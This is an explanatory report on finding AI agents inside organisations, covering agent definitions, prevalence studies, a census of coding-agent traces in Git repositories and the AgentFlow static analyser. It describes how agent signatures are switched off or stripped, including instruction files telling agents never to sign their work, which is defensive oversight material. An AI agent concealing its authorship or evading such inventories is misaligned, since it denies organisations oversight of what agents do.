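# Finding the AI agents that run inside an organisation: code repository scanning and eBPF monitoring

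## What agent discovery is and why software inventories miss agents

Agent discovery means finding out which AI agents run on an organisation's machines, in its services and from its source code. It grew out of the inventories that security teams keep to find shadow IT, the software that employees bring in without their IT department's approval. Shadow AI, the unapproved use of AI tools, began with people pasting text into a chatbot in a browser, where network controls could record the visit. Besides answering questions, an agent runs commands, edits files and calls other services, usually with the rights of the person who started it.

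Repository scanning looks for agents, or traces of them, in stored code, configuration files and change history. eBPF monitoring records what programs do while they run, using a Linux feature that checks small programs and runs them in the core of the operating system. Organisations need these methods because their existing records were designed for software that somebody buys and installs.

### What counts as an agent

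People use the word "agent" loosely, but a search for agents needs a definition that someone can check on a machine. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, a study of unapproved agents on Windows laptops, Canale and Soulis (2026) set three tests. An agent reaches a language model, either through a remote service or on the same machine. It runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions. It also has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command shell, the file system or a browser.

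A program must meet all three conditions to count as an agent. A program that sends each customer email to a model and files the summary does not qualify, because it has no tools and the model does not decide what happens next. A standalone MCP server does not qualify either. It offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024, and waits for an agent to call it. A commercial coding assistant qualifies, and a script of a few dozen lines can too. The definition does not depend on whether a company has approved the program, since one company may permit a program that another forbids.

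People who look for agents may be looking for different things. Often they want to find a coding agent in use, which is a product such as Claude Code or Codex that writes or changes software. It has a name, an installer and configuration files, and it may also leave traces in the repositories where it works. A repository is a project's folder of code and the history of that code. Each saved change in the history is a commit, which records what changed, when, and under whose name.

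An agent program is source code that defines an agent, usually built on an agent framework such as CrewAI. The organisation's own developers write it, for example to sort support tickets. It can stay in a repository for months before anybody starts it, and then it may run on a server where no employee logs in. For agent programs, the security team wants to know which agents the code defines and which tools those agents can reach.

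A home-made agent exists only as a script, with no installer, product name or publisher's signature, and its author may never put it in a repository. It can become an agent program, whether or not anyone notices, if a colleague commits the script and sets it running on a company server.

### One script on one laptop

Suppose a developer wants help with failing tests and writes this, in outline:

```
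history = [task]
while True:
    reply = ask_model(history)
    command = extract_command(reply)
    if command is None:
        break
    output = run_in_shell(command)
    history += [reply, output]
```

The script sends the task to a model, extracts a shell command from the reply, runs it, and sends the result back with the conversation so far. It repeats this until a reply contains no command. The script passes all three tests for an agent. Real agents are not much longer. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes a coding agent with a 100-line core loop and the bash shell as its only tool. In *Code Golf*, Mann reduced a working agent written in PHP to 594 bytes, using a model on the same computer.

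When the developer starts the script, the operating system creates a process, which is one running copy of a program, with a number, an owner and a parent process that started it. The process list shows the name of the Python interpreter, because the script is only a file that Python reads. To open a file, start another program or send data, a process must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. The process makes several system calls in each turn of the loop to exchange data with the model, start a shell and read what the shell printed.

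The script connects to its model service using a DNS name, such as api.openai.com. The Domain Name System translates that name into the numerical address that the connection goes to. Many unrelated services can share one address when they sit behind a content-delivery network, a fleet of servers that relays traffic for many sites, so the address alone may not reveal which service the script is contacting. TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, scrambles the contents of the connection. Equipment along the route can log the address, the timing, the volume of traffic and often the server's name, but ordinarily not the prompt.

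The developer might also run the script in a container, which gives a process its own view of files and the network but still uses the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own kernel, so the host's process list shows the virtual machine but not the processes inside it.

A homemade agent can leave much less evidence than a commercial product. On one workstation, Canale and Soulis compared Claude Code with a short Python script that imitated an agent's behaviour. They sorted the evidence into six layers: software identity, running processes, network, installation, configuration and history. Claude Code left traces in all six, including an editor extension, a global software package, configuration folders and a dated project history. The script left two traces, a connection to the model service and a shell, and Canale and Soulis write that nothing remains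 if either is removed.

### Why three ordinary records leave it out

An installed-software list draws on what installers write to disk and to the system's registry. The developer's script had no installer, so the list shows only Python, the same entry it has for colleagues who use Python for other work. Even when the list includes an agent, it shows that someone installed it, not whether anyone uses it.

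A web proxy can log the script's calls to a model, but it doesn't identify the process that made them. Organisations route staff web traffic through this server, which logs the destinations and compares them with a catalogue of known services. If the script calls a well-known provider directly, the proxy logs the same kind of entry as it does for an approved internal application that calls that provider. Some companies have their proxy decrypt traffic for inspection, which adds the text of the request but still doesn't identify the process.

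Small changes to the script remove even that line, or make it unreadable. If the script uses an aggregator, a company that resells many models behind one interface, the log shows the aggregator's name instead of the provider's. A relay can put any name there. Microsoft's cloud-discovery product has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications and, as Canale and Soulis point out, is designed to discover only those. A laptop at home may bypass the proxy unless it has a proxy client. Encrypted Client Hello, a standard published in March 2026, encrypts the server's name, although DNS queries and addresses can still reveal it. Mann's 594-byte agent sends its prompts to a model on the same machine, so that traffic never reaches a proxy.

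An approval register misses agents because people do not enter them. It lists only what people asked to use and what someone allowed. Writing forty lines of Python does not feel like acquiring software, there is no invoice to trigger a review, and the developer may not know that a policy exists. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) describes agents arriving as plugins, as features that somebody switches on in a web service, or as quick internal scripts that end up with access to several systems. Many organisations do not require approval at all. According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), 38 percent of the breached organisations in IBM's latest study required IT approval before anyone deployed AI, down from 45 percent a year earlier.

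The remaining traces are the encrypted connection and the shell commands, but neither is unique to agents. Installing a software package also produces both, a problem that Canale and Soulis tested under controlled conditions. Any method that relies on such limited evidence will miss some agents and mistake other software for agents. Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of a tool's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of real agents that it reports. If a network has ten agents and a tool raises eight alerts, six of them correct, its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent.

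### What the prevalence figures count

Canale and Soulis support their case for discovery with two widely quoted figures. Both are less well supported in their original sources than they appear when quoted.

Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) found that 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43 percent ran two or more AI coding tools. The data are telemetry from the security company's own scans, and the post doesn't explain how it chose the environments. Developers whose machines run a scanner for agent tools are probably more likely than most to have agent tools. Snyk also had a commercial interest, since it used findings from the same research to launch a product for securing coding agents.

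The figure is still good evidence that tooling for agents is common among developers. It does not count agents, since an MCP server is not an agent, and it does not count unapproved software. On unapproved software, Canale and Soulis write that MCP servers "were found" on developer machines outside the central inventory, but Snyk, their source, wrote only that they "may be installed" there and gave no number.

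The second figure comes from IBM (2025), which found that 37 percent of breached organisations had policies to manage AI or detect shadow AI. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study among 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. An organisation can have a policy without being able to find an agent, so the figure is at best an upper limit on the share that could find one. Among organisations with a policy, 34 percent regularly audited for unapproved AI, which is roughly one in eight of the whole sample.

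The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations and breaches up to February 2026 (IBM, 2026), and ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares its results with the earlier ones. The share of organisations with a policy in place fell from 37 to 32 percent and the share with no policy fell from 41 to 35 percent, while the share with a policy still in draft rose from 22 to 33 percent. Security incidents involving shadow AI rose from 20 to 43 percent of the sample.

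That last jump is large, but Ponemon draws a new sample each year rather than following the same companies. The sample is also non-statistical, and Ponemon's researchers think it leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. ComplexDiscovery thinks it more likely than not that the true position is worse than reported, but adds that the study's design cannot show which way the sample is biased. IBM sells security products that the findings favour.

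Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found that 68 percent were highly confident in their view of the agents they had, yet 82 percent had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. These agents were most often found in internal automation or scripting environments, named by 51 percent, which is where agents built in-house would be. The press release's headline states that 82 percent of enterprises have unknown agents now, but the survey figure refers to agents that had already been discovered. Token Security, which sells agent discovery, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

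Snyk's *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026) reports agentic architecture in 33 percent of more than 3,000 customer accounts, based on scans of about 1.39 million repositories. An edition published in January, based on far fewer customers, reported 28 percent. The "two-thirds" in the title deserves more suspicion because it doesn't measure what security teams knew. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) explains that Snyk compared the count of all the AI components it detected with the count of models alone and got a ratio of about three to one.

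None of these studies counts home-made agents on real machines. Canale and Soulis list a field study of that kind as future work.

### Could unapproved tools multiply without limit?

Agents also write scripts, set up automations and install MCP servers, and some of what they make is itself an agent. Canale and Soulis built a small model of where this could lead. Let X be the stock of unapproved tools and A the number of employees using an unapproved agent. Each month every such employee adds ρ tools and the organisation retires a share δ of the stock. A fraction φ of the stock consists of agentic tools, each of which makes σ new ones. Then

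X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X + ρ · A

If σφ is smaller than δ, the stock levels off. If it is larger, the stock grows exponentially, however few employees there are, because agent-made tools multiply faster than the organisation retires them. In the paper's example, ρ is 0.5 and σφ is 0.10. If the organisation retires 5 percent of tools a month, the stock grows by at least 5 percent a month. If it retires 15 percent, the stock levels off at ten tools per employee, still ten times the level calculated for shadow IT without agents.

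Those values are invented to show the two regimes. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ, the rate at which agentic tools make further tools without a person involved, and they do not claim that any organisation is past the threshold. Their model is also linear, which builds in exponential growth, and it leaves out computing budgets, people's attention and the finite number of tasks worth automating. Only the argument about δ needs no parameter values. Some tools fall out of use on their own, but an organisation cannot deliberately retire tools it has not found.

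## Traces that coding agents leave in repositories: a census of 180 million

Coding agents are the easiest agents to find in records that an organisation already keeps, because much of their work ends up in its repositories. Git, the program that manages most repositories, stores the author's name and email address with every commit, along with a message about the change. When a developer commits with the help of Claude Code, the record often looks like this:

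```
Author:  Ana Silva <ana@example.com>

    Fix date parsing in invoices

    Co-Authored-By: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

The last line is a trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message, and it lists Claude as a second author. Git does not verify names, addresses or trailers, and anybody can type them, so a trace is an unverified claim that an agent took part.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched for traces of coding agents in World of Code, a research index of more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other hosting sites. They sorted the traces into four types, and most of their results show how little a search for any one type finds.

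### Four types of trace

Some agents, including the open-source coding agent OpenHands, commit under their own accounts. A scanner can find OpenHands commits by looking up one email address in an index of authors. This search returned 7,972 commits in data up to December 2024. For Claude Code, Khosravani and Mockus looked for noreply@anthropic.com in the author's address. That search misses the commit above because its author is Ana Silva.

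The scanner uses a regular expression, a formal pattern for text, to search commit messages for the co-author trailer or a fixed phrase such as "Generated with Claude Code". Replit, a service for building applications with an agent, commits code automatically and puts "Generated by Replit" in the message.

Aider, an open-source agent that runs in a terminal, has no central account. It adds a suffix to the developer's own name, so Ana Silva becomes "Ana Silva (aider)". The scanner has to check every author name in the index for that ending. World of Code normally merges the different spellings of one person's name, which would remove the suffix, so Khosravani and Mockus matched the names as Git stored them.

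Other tools leave commits that look entirely human, and the only evidence is a configuration file in the repository, such as copilot-instructions.md for GitHub Copilot, .cursorrules for the code editor Cursor, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code. Many of these files hold plain-language instructions that the agent reads before it starts work. The scanner compares the end of each file's path with a list of known names. Khosravani and Mockus put a tool in this group when fewer than 0.5 percent of commits carried any trace of it.

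An agent can leave more than one type of trace, and the types change as the product changes. In the December 2024 data, Copilot was visible almost entirely through configuration files. By the October 2025 snapshot, GitHub had added a Copilot agent that commits under its own account, and that account had made 1,127,201 commits in 85,739 projects.

### How many of the matches are right

The census uses three snapshots of World of Code, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. Khosravani and Mockus removed forks, which are copies of a project that share its history, to avoid counting the same commit many times. Their list of forks dates from December 2024, so some later copies may remain. Each snapshot covers more repositories than the one before and lacks many commits from the weeks just before its cutoff, so the difference between two snapshots does not measure the rate of adoption.

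To measure precision, they sampled matches for each agent and type of trace, read the commits and marked each match as right, wrong or uncertain. They report 495 labels, although the sample sizes they list add up to 485. The table gives the share of matches that were right, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Trace | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% (96.0–100) | 100% (96.0–100) |
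| Message signature | 75.0% (64.5–83.2) | 90.5% (83.0–94.9) |
| Suffix on author's name | 78.9% (63.7–88.9) | 86.8% (72.7–94.2) |
| Configuration file | not checked | 92.0% (81.2–96.8) |

These percentages pool several agents, and the samples were not proportional to the number of commits. The target was 30 commits for a few important agents and 8 for each of the others. The percentages therefore do not show that a quarter of the Claude Code commits found through messages in October 2025 were false. The 92 percent for configuration files is the share that really were agent configuration files, and it does not measure whether anyone used the agent.

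Names cause many of the errors. One pattern matched commits whose author name was displayed as "Claude", including commits by people called Claude. In the samples of eight commits, none were correct matches in the October 2025 snapshot and half were in the April 2026 one. An early pattern for OpenAI's Codex matched any commit message containing "codex", including messages about unrelated projects with that word in their names.

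Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, met the same problem when they searched the commits that GitHub's security advisories cite as fixes. Their rules linked 498 advisories to coding agents, but they discarded 29 of these because the rules had mistaken two human contributors named Devin for the coding agent. One of the two had worked on a single repository, but the commits there affected 32 advisories. A company with an employee called Devin or Claude could get hundreds of false matches, which a short list of exceptions would remove.

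Khosravani and Mockus could not hand-check the December 2024 snapshot because its data were no longer available. Several of the census's most striking figures come from that snapshot, including those for Copilot's configuration files and Aider.

Precision also doesn't measure what a pattern misses. In the October 2025 data, the phrase "Generated by Replit" matched four commits. When Khosravani and Mockus added Replit-Commit-Author, a trailer that Replit also uses, the count rose to 312,705. They had reported 385,668 commits for "Generated by Replit" in the December 2024 snapshot, and they do not explain the drop to four in the next.

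### Bot accounts show one Claude Code commit in thirty

In the October 2025 snapshot, the search by author address found 28,154 Claude Code commits. All methods together found 850,157, in 17,295 projects. The address search found only 3.3 percent of the known commits because Claude Code usually names the developer as author and itself as co-author, as in Ana Silva's commit.

Khosravani and Mockus write that the message search added 821,824 commits to the 28,154, but the sum is 849,978, which is 179 fewer than their published total. The gap is about 0.02 percent and does not affect the thirty-to-one ratio. Their abstract also pairs the 886,122 Claude Code commits in the April 2026 snapshot with a count of 17,295 projects, which comes from the earlier snapshot.

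A search for configuration files can badly undercount the use of Aider. The December 2024 snapshot contained only four Aider configuration files, but author names revealed 355 developers who had used Aider and 25,215 commits made with it.

For Copilot the result was the reverse, with configuration files in 92,276 projects but traces in fewer than 0.5 percent of commits. However, Khosravani and Mockus give the same number in another table as a count of file versions, and compare it with 211,166 file versions in April 2026. If 92,276 is a count of projects, the apparent doubling compares two different units. It is also doubtful whether those projects had an agent at all, because a chat window that suggests code is not an agent by the definition used here. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, note that Copilot and Cursor offered chat inside the code editor at the start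 of 2025 and began to add agent-like functions during that year.

In the April 2026 snapshot, 315,426 projects had at least one commit with an agent trace. Within those projects, agents' share of non-bot commits rose from 1.6 percent in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026. Claude Code made half of the commits counted in the published list of agents, but the list omits Copilot's agent, which had led in October.

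### Pull requests reveal other agents

A pull request is a proposal to merge commits into a project's main code, which somebody usually reviews on the hosting site before the merge. Khosravani and Mockus compared their census with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census, October 2025 |
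|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two columns cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, but comparing repositories over the same months gives similar results. The commit search found 7,102 repositories that used Claude Code, and 79 percent of them were missing from the pull request data. The commit search found 37 of the 84,704 repositories that AIDev lists as using Codex. Devin is an exception because it appears in both commits and pull requests, and 3,657 of its repositories are in both datasets.

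Khosravani and Mockus attribute the split to how the work reaches the main code. Codex and Cursor often run on the vendor's servers and open a pull request, which the project then squash-merges. Squash merging replaces all the commits in a pull request with one new commit, and the agent's signature can disappear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also warns that squash merges erase this evidence. Segal and colleagues are more cautious, saying that whether the co-author trailers survive depends on how the project composes the new commit's message.

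The zero for Cursor has another explanation. Khosravani and Mockus describe only one signature for Cursor's commits, a suffix in square brackets after the author's name, and Cursor does not appear to use it. Other researchers found Cursor commits by searching for different signatures. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,700 matches on GitHub in October 2025 for the address cursoragent@cursor.com. The claim that commits and pull requests show nearly separate groups of agents is well supported for Codex and Claude Code, but for Cursor it depends partly on a missing search pattern.

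### Why nobody knows the true recall

Calculating recall requires a complete list of real agent commits, including those without a signature, and no such list exists for public code. Khosravani and Mockus instead report relative recall, the share that one method finds of everything their methods found together. Because their total is a lower bound, the true undercount from bot accounts could be much larger than thirty to one.

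In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues tried to estimate the hidden part, counting projects instead of commits. They examined 128,018 active GitHub projects in February 2026 and found agent files, or mentions of such files, in 15,467 of them. Another 12,951 had no such files but did have commits or pull requests with an agent's trace. The two groups make up 22.2 percent of the projects.

Of the projects with evidence of agents in their files, 61 percent also had agent commits. If the same share of agent-using projects without such files have agent commits, the 12,951 found through their commits are 61 percent of a real total of about 21,220, and overall adoption rises to 28.7 percent.

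The estimate depends on that assumption and could be too low or too high. Developers who want to leave no trace will probably keep the files out of the repository and also switch off the signatures, in which case the real number is higher. But some of the projects with files and no agent commits may have stopped using the agent, in which case more than 61 percent of real users leave signatures and the estimate is too high. Robbes and colleagues call the estimate a very rough approximation.

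Detectors might also recognise unsigned agent commits from their content. Horikawa, Li and colleagues tested this in *Agent or Human?* (2026), using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public projects. They removed the agents' signatures and names, then trained several detectors on what remained. About 6 percent of the test commits came from known agents. The best detector found half of these, but only a third of the commits it flagged came from known agents. Some of the apparent mistakes may be unsigned agent commits, which are labelled as human in the dataset.

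The detectors depended mainly on length. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human message. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, most of the signal disappeared. They also trained the detectors without Claude Code examples, then tested them on its commits. The previously best detector, which uses the words of the message and the code, ranked a Claude Code commit above a human one 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A company could use such scores to decide which commits to look at first, but not to show that a particular developer had an agent.

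### Settings and conventions that change the traces

The two papers by Robbes and colleagues are the most complete guide to what a scanner should look for. By February 2026 the researchers had 196 patterns for 63 agents: 93 for files, 79 for authors and co-authors, 20 for branch names, and 4 for pull request labels. A branch is a separate line of work within a repository, and some agents begin the names of theirs with a prefix. The prefix is the best available trace of Codex. In October 2025, GitHub returned about 2.1 million matches for branches beginning with "codex/", compared with 305 for the co-author address codex@openai.com.

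Manual checks showed that the patterns were precise. Reviewers found 8 clear errors and 19 borderline cases among 399 matched commits, and one error among 398 pull requests. They found no clear errors among the files, partly because the team had already dropped the pattern for CONVENTIONS.md. Aider's documentation recommends a file with that name, but most such files hold coding rules for human developers.

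Agents leave most of these traces by default, but users can turn many of them off. Claude Code has a setting that removes its signature from commits, and Codex has one that changes the prefix of its branches. Robbes and colleagues also saw instruction files that tell the agent never to sign its work, and in *Agentic Much?* they describe a project that automatically deletes the labels Codex adds. Many developers unintentionally leave out the signature by reading the agent's changes and then committing them by hand.

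Vendors also change the defaults. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Microsoft changed the default for adding Copilot as a co-author in its code editor, Visual Studio Code, in three consecutive releases. A count of Copilot trailers over those months would rise and fall with the setting, even if Copilot use stayed constant.

File names have also changed. Cursor moved from a single .cursorrules file to a .cursor directory. AGENTS.md began as the instruction file for Codex, but dozens of agents now read it, so it shows that a project has prepared for an agent but not which one. Khosravani and Mockus still list it under Codex, with 134,810 file versions. Even a file named after a product does not prove which agent a project uses, because the agent in the code editor Zed also reads instruction files written for other agents.

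The signatures for Codex have also changed since the census. Khosravani and Mockus searched for "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli". *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) describes a setting that either adds the trailer "Co-authored-by: Codex", which neither phrase matches, or leaves it out. Anyone who runs a scanner over several years therefore has to record when each pattern was valid. Robbes and colleagues have started a shared collection that does this.

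### Searching a company's own repositories

All of these measurements come from public code. Horikawa and colleagues say that their sample does not represent private repositories. Robbes and colleagues expect companies to use agents more than open-source projects do, because employers pay for the subscriptions, but they have no data on private code to test this. The published percentages are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many agents a particular company has.

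A security team with read access to its company's repositories could easily run the same search, because the method needs no public index. Segal and colleagues used Git's own log command on complete local copies of 7,643 repositories. They first searched broadly for agents' names and file paths, then kept only the commits that met an exact rule, such as having a well-formed trailer or a known account name.

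A company's scanner could also have access to more data than the researchers had. World of Code holds commits and files, but a company's hosting service also keeps pull requests, with their branch names, labels and original commits. If the company squash-merges its pull requests, these records are the place to look for Codex and similar agents. *Agentic Much?* describes how to link pull requests to commits, with the scanner marking a merged commit if its pull request carries an agent's mark. This can overstate the agent's part, since one squashed commit may combine an agent's work with a person's.

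Some commercial tools search only for configuration files. OpenRewrite's *Find AI agents configuration files* documents one such scan, which customers of the software company Moderne can run on their own code. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes and colleagues found evidence in files in 54 percent of the projects where they detected any agent, so a scan of files alone would have missed nearly half of them. Commits and pull requests revealed 79 percent.

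A file scan should at least include .gitignore, the file that lists what Git must leave out of the repository. Developers often list an agent's files there to keep them private, but the entry itself reveals the agent. Robbes and colleagues found 2,606 projects where a line in .gitignore was the only file evidence of an agent. Other developers keep their agent settings in a separate personal repository, which a scan of the company's projects will not find.

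A configuration file does not prove that a project uses a coding agent. A CLAUDE.md file shows that somebody once prepared the project for Claude Code, but that person may have tried it only briefly or copied the file from another project. Khosravani and Mockus searched for Claude's signature in the commits of the 21,078 projects that had Claude configuration files in the April 2026 snapshot, and found it in 13,407 of them (63.6 percent).

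Two other studies obtained similar results. In *Agentic Much?*, 64.5 percent of the projects with files for any agent also had agent commits. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) found agent commits in 1,219 (56 percent) of 2,168 repositories with files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. All three studies identified agent use by its signatures, so their agreement does not explain the remaining projects. Some may have abandoned the agent, and others may use it every day with the signature switched off.

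When a security team finds a configuration file but no agent commits, it makes sense to ask the people who work on the project whether they use the agent. The file's history shows who added it and when. Some configuration files also list the commands an agent may run without approval and the MCP servers it can reach, which helps in judging the risk even if the agent turns out to be idle.

A company, unlike researchers, can also require signatures. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that projects require developers to disclose an agent's work in a trailer, and check for the trailer automatically when a change arrives. Codex lets a team store its signature setting in the repository, so everyone on the project gets the same trailer. Such a rule would improve recall among developers who follow it. An automatic check can confirm that a trailer has the right form, but it cannot determine whether an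 agent wrote the code in a commit that has no trailer.

An inventory of agents needs to identify people and machines, but repository traces are attached to commits and projects. A signed commit usually identifies the developer and the date, which is enough to ask the developer about the agent. It does not identify the computer or show whether the agent is running now. An agent that only reads code, answers support tickets or works in a cloud console may never make a commit.

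The home-made script from the previous section would leave none of the four types of trace. If it commits a change through the shell, Git records the developer's name and whatever message the model wrote. If the developer adds the script itself to a repository, finding it takes a tool that analyses source code for agent definitions.

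## Finding agent programs by reading their source code: AgentFlow

When developers commit an agent program to a repository, the code contains much of its design, including the model it uses, its instructions and the tools it can call. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can recover that design. For example, it can find an agent that sorts support tickets even if the agent has never made a commit itself.

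In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a static analyser for programs that use an agent framework and tested it on 5,399 GitHub projects. AgentFlow lists the agents in a program and identifies how they connect to prompts, tools, memory and each other.

### Three depths of search on one program

Wang and colleagues explain their method with a short program that contains two agents. In outline, it looks like this:

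```
memory = SQLiteSession("ResearchMem")

@function_tool
def web_search(query): ...

send_email = HostedMCPTool(MAIL_SERVER, require_approval="always")

ops = Agent("OpsAgent", model="gpt-4o",
            instructions=OPS_PROMPT, tools=[send_email])

research = Agent("ResearchAgent", model="gpt-4o",
                 instructions=RESEARCH_PROMPT,
                 tools=[web_search], handoffs=[ops])

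Runner.run(research, user_request, session=memory)
```

The program uses the OpenAI Agents SDK, a framework for building agents. ResearchAgent searches the web and can hand the task to OpsAgent. OpsAgent can send email through an MCP server, but only with approval. The framework's Runner supplies the agent loop, so the program's own code doesn't contain one. A scanner must therefore support the framework to recognise an agent here.

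The quickest way to search is to read only the dependency list, the file in which a project names the outside packages it needs. For this program, the list contains openai-agents. That shows that the project lists an agent framework as a dependency, but not how many agents it defines, if any. The entry may be left over from an abandoned experiment, or the project may be a tutorial. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, gathered agent projects by searching for dependency entries, imports and uses of eight frameworks, then removed tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves. They do not say how many projects they removed, so we cannot tell from the paper how often such a search is misleading.

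A deeper search parses the code into a syntax tree, which represents each definition, function call and argument separately. The scanner looks for calls to the Agent constructor, which creates an agent, and for functions marked as tools. It ignores comments that contain the same words, which a plain text search would match. Agent Audit, a security scanner that Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) describe in *AGENT AUDIT*, recognises 12 ways of marking a function as a tool and reads nine formats of MCP configuration file. It takes 0.87 seconds to scan about 22,000 lines of Python.

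AgentFlow also recovers how the parts of a program connect, such as which agent can send email and that each email needs approval. A list of two agents and two tools does not show this. The table compares what the three searches would report for the example.

| Search | Report for the example program |
|---|---|
| Dependency list | The project uses openai-agents |
| Syntax tree | Two agents, two tools, the model gpt-4o and a memory store, with the line where each appears |
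| Connections | ResearchAgent can search the web and hand over to OpsAgent, and OpsAgent can send email after approval |

Real tools do not fit these levels exactly. Some syntax-tree scanners also recover simple connections, such as the order of steps in a workflow.

### How AgentFlow builds its graph

AgentFlow represents a program as an agent dependency graph. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, capabilities (mainly tools and MCP servers), memory stores and control policies, such as the approval rule for email. The edges record how the nodes depend on each other, and AgentFlow builds them in three stages.

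AgentFlow first translates the code into facts that have the same form for every framework. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 143 constructs in five frameworks: the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangChain with its companion LangGraph, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Semantic Kernel. In the example, the rules match two Agent constructors, a tool and an MCP connection. AgentFlow also traces each name back to its definition, which links "send_email" in OpsAgent's list of tools to the MCP connection defined above it. One resulting fact is that OpsAgent has the capability SendEmail, and another is that ResearchAgent may transfer control to OpsAgent.

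Next, AgentFlow connects the parts of each agent. It links OpsAgent to its prompt, its model and SendEmail, and attaches the approval policy to SendEmail. It links ResearchAgent to its own prompt and model, WebSearch and the memory store.

The last stage adds the links between agents. AgentFlow records the handoff as a link from ResearchAgent to OpsAgent, along with the message passed. If one agent writes to a memory store that another reads, AgentFlow also records that information can pass between them through the store.

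The finished graph has three kinds of edge, which share the same nodes:

| Edge | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Two parts belong together; the edge has no direction | OpsAgent — SendEmail |
| Control flow | Execution may pass from one node to the next | ResearchAgent → OpsAgent → ApprovalPolicy → SendEmail |
| Data flow | Information may pass from one node to the next | WebSearch → ResearchAgent → OpsAgent |

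AgentFlow represents approvals as steps in its control-flow graph. Each possible transfer of control is a triple (a, g, t), where a is an agent, g is the policy that guards the transfer, and t is the agent or capability that receives control. A transfer with no policy becomes the single edge a → t, while a guarded transfer becomes two edges, a → g → t.

Whether ResearchAgent hands over the task depends on the model's output during the run, so AgentFlow's graph includes every transfer that the code permits. Some paths in the graph may never occur, but a security team usually wants an inventory to include them.

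### Turning the graph into an inventory

An agent bill of materials lists an application's agents, models, prompts and tools, and how they connect. It extends the software bill of materials, which many companies already use to list the packages in their software. In *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), Dutta and Moharir argue that an inventory of agents must also record what the system is allowed to do. The name of an email package, for example, does not show that an agent can use it to write to customers.

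AgentFlow produces the bill by starting at each agent and following the component edges:

BOM(P) = {(a, x) : component edges lead from agent a to x}

Here P is the program, and x can be a prompt, model, capability, memory store or other agent. Taken literally, this formula lists too much, because component edges have no direction. A path leads from OpsAgent back through ResearchAgent to WebSearch, so the bill would list web search under OpsAgent, even though OpsAgent cannot hand work back to ResearchAgent. A team that wants to know what an agent can call should also check the control-flow edges.

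Wang and colleagues also use the graph to look for prompt-to-tool risks, where text in a prompt may influence what an agent does with a sensitive tool. AgentFlow reports a prompt p, an agent a and a tool c when three conditions hold:

1. Data can flow from p to a.
2. Control can pass from a to c.
3. Data from a can enter the arguments of c.

The conditions do not cover approvals, so applying them to the example would flag the path from OpsAgent's prompt to SendEmail even though every email needs approval. A flagged path is therefore a reason to read the code, but it does not prove that an attacker could misuse the tool.

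### What the evaluation measured

Wang and colleagues collected their 5,399 Python projects by searching GitHub for imports of the five frameworks, then dropped forks, archived projects and those without a recognised framework construct. About 71 percent use LangChain or LangGraph, and only 41 use Semantic Kernel. Because every project had to import one of the five frameworks, the evaluation does not measure how many agent programs a company would miss if some of its developers work without them.

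The AgentFlow paper compares its tool with two open-source syntax-tree tools, Agent-Wiz and Agentic Radar. It uses a sample of 60 projects, 20 each for LangChain/LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

| | AgentFlow | Agent-Wiz | Agentic Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects analysed | 59 | 60 | 31 |
| Agents | 738 | 284 | 149 |
| Capabilities | 314 | 35 | 54 |
| Control-flow links | 639 | 185 | 352 |
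| Data-flow links | 1,222 | none | none |

AgentFlow timed out on one large project, while Agentic Radar failed on 29, which accounts for some of AgentFlow's lead. On the projects it could analyse, Agentic Radar found about 11 control-flow links per project, about as many as AgentFlow. AgentFlow's lead is clearer in finding agents, tools and data flow.

These numbers are counts, which false detections can inflate. Two of the researchers checked the tool's graphs against the source code for errors, but the paper gives no error rate, so the precision and recall of AgentFlow's agent detection are unknown.

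The results for prompt-to-tool risks are the closest to an accuracy figure. AgentFlow reported 4,357 findings in 238 projects, or 4.4 percent of the corpus. The abstract refers to 238 risks, but that is the number of projects. In 129 of the projects, the agent could send data outside the program, in 74 it could reach files, in 42 it could query a database, and in 41 it could run commands or code. Some projects are in more than one group.

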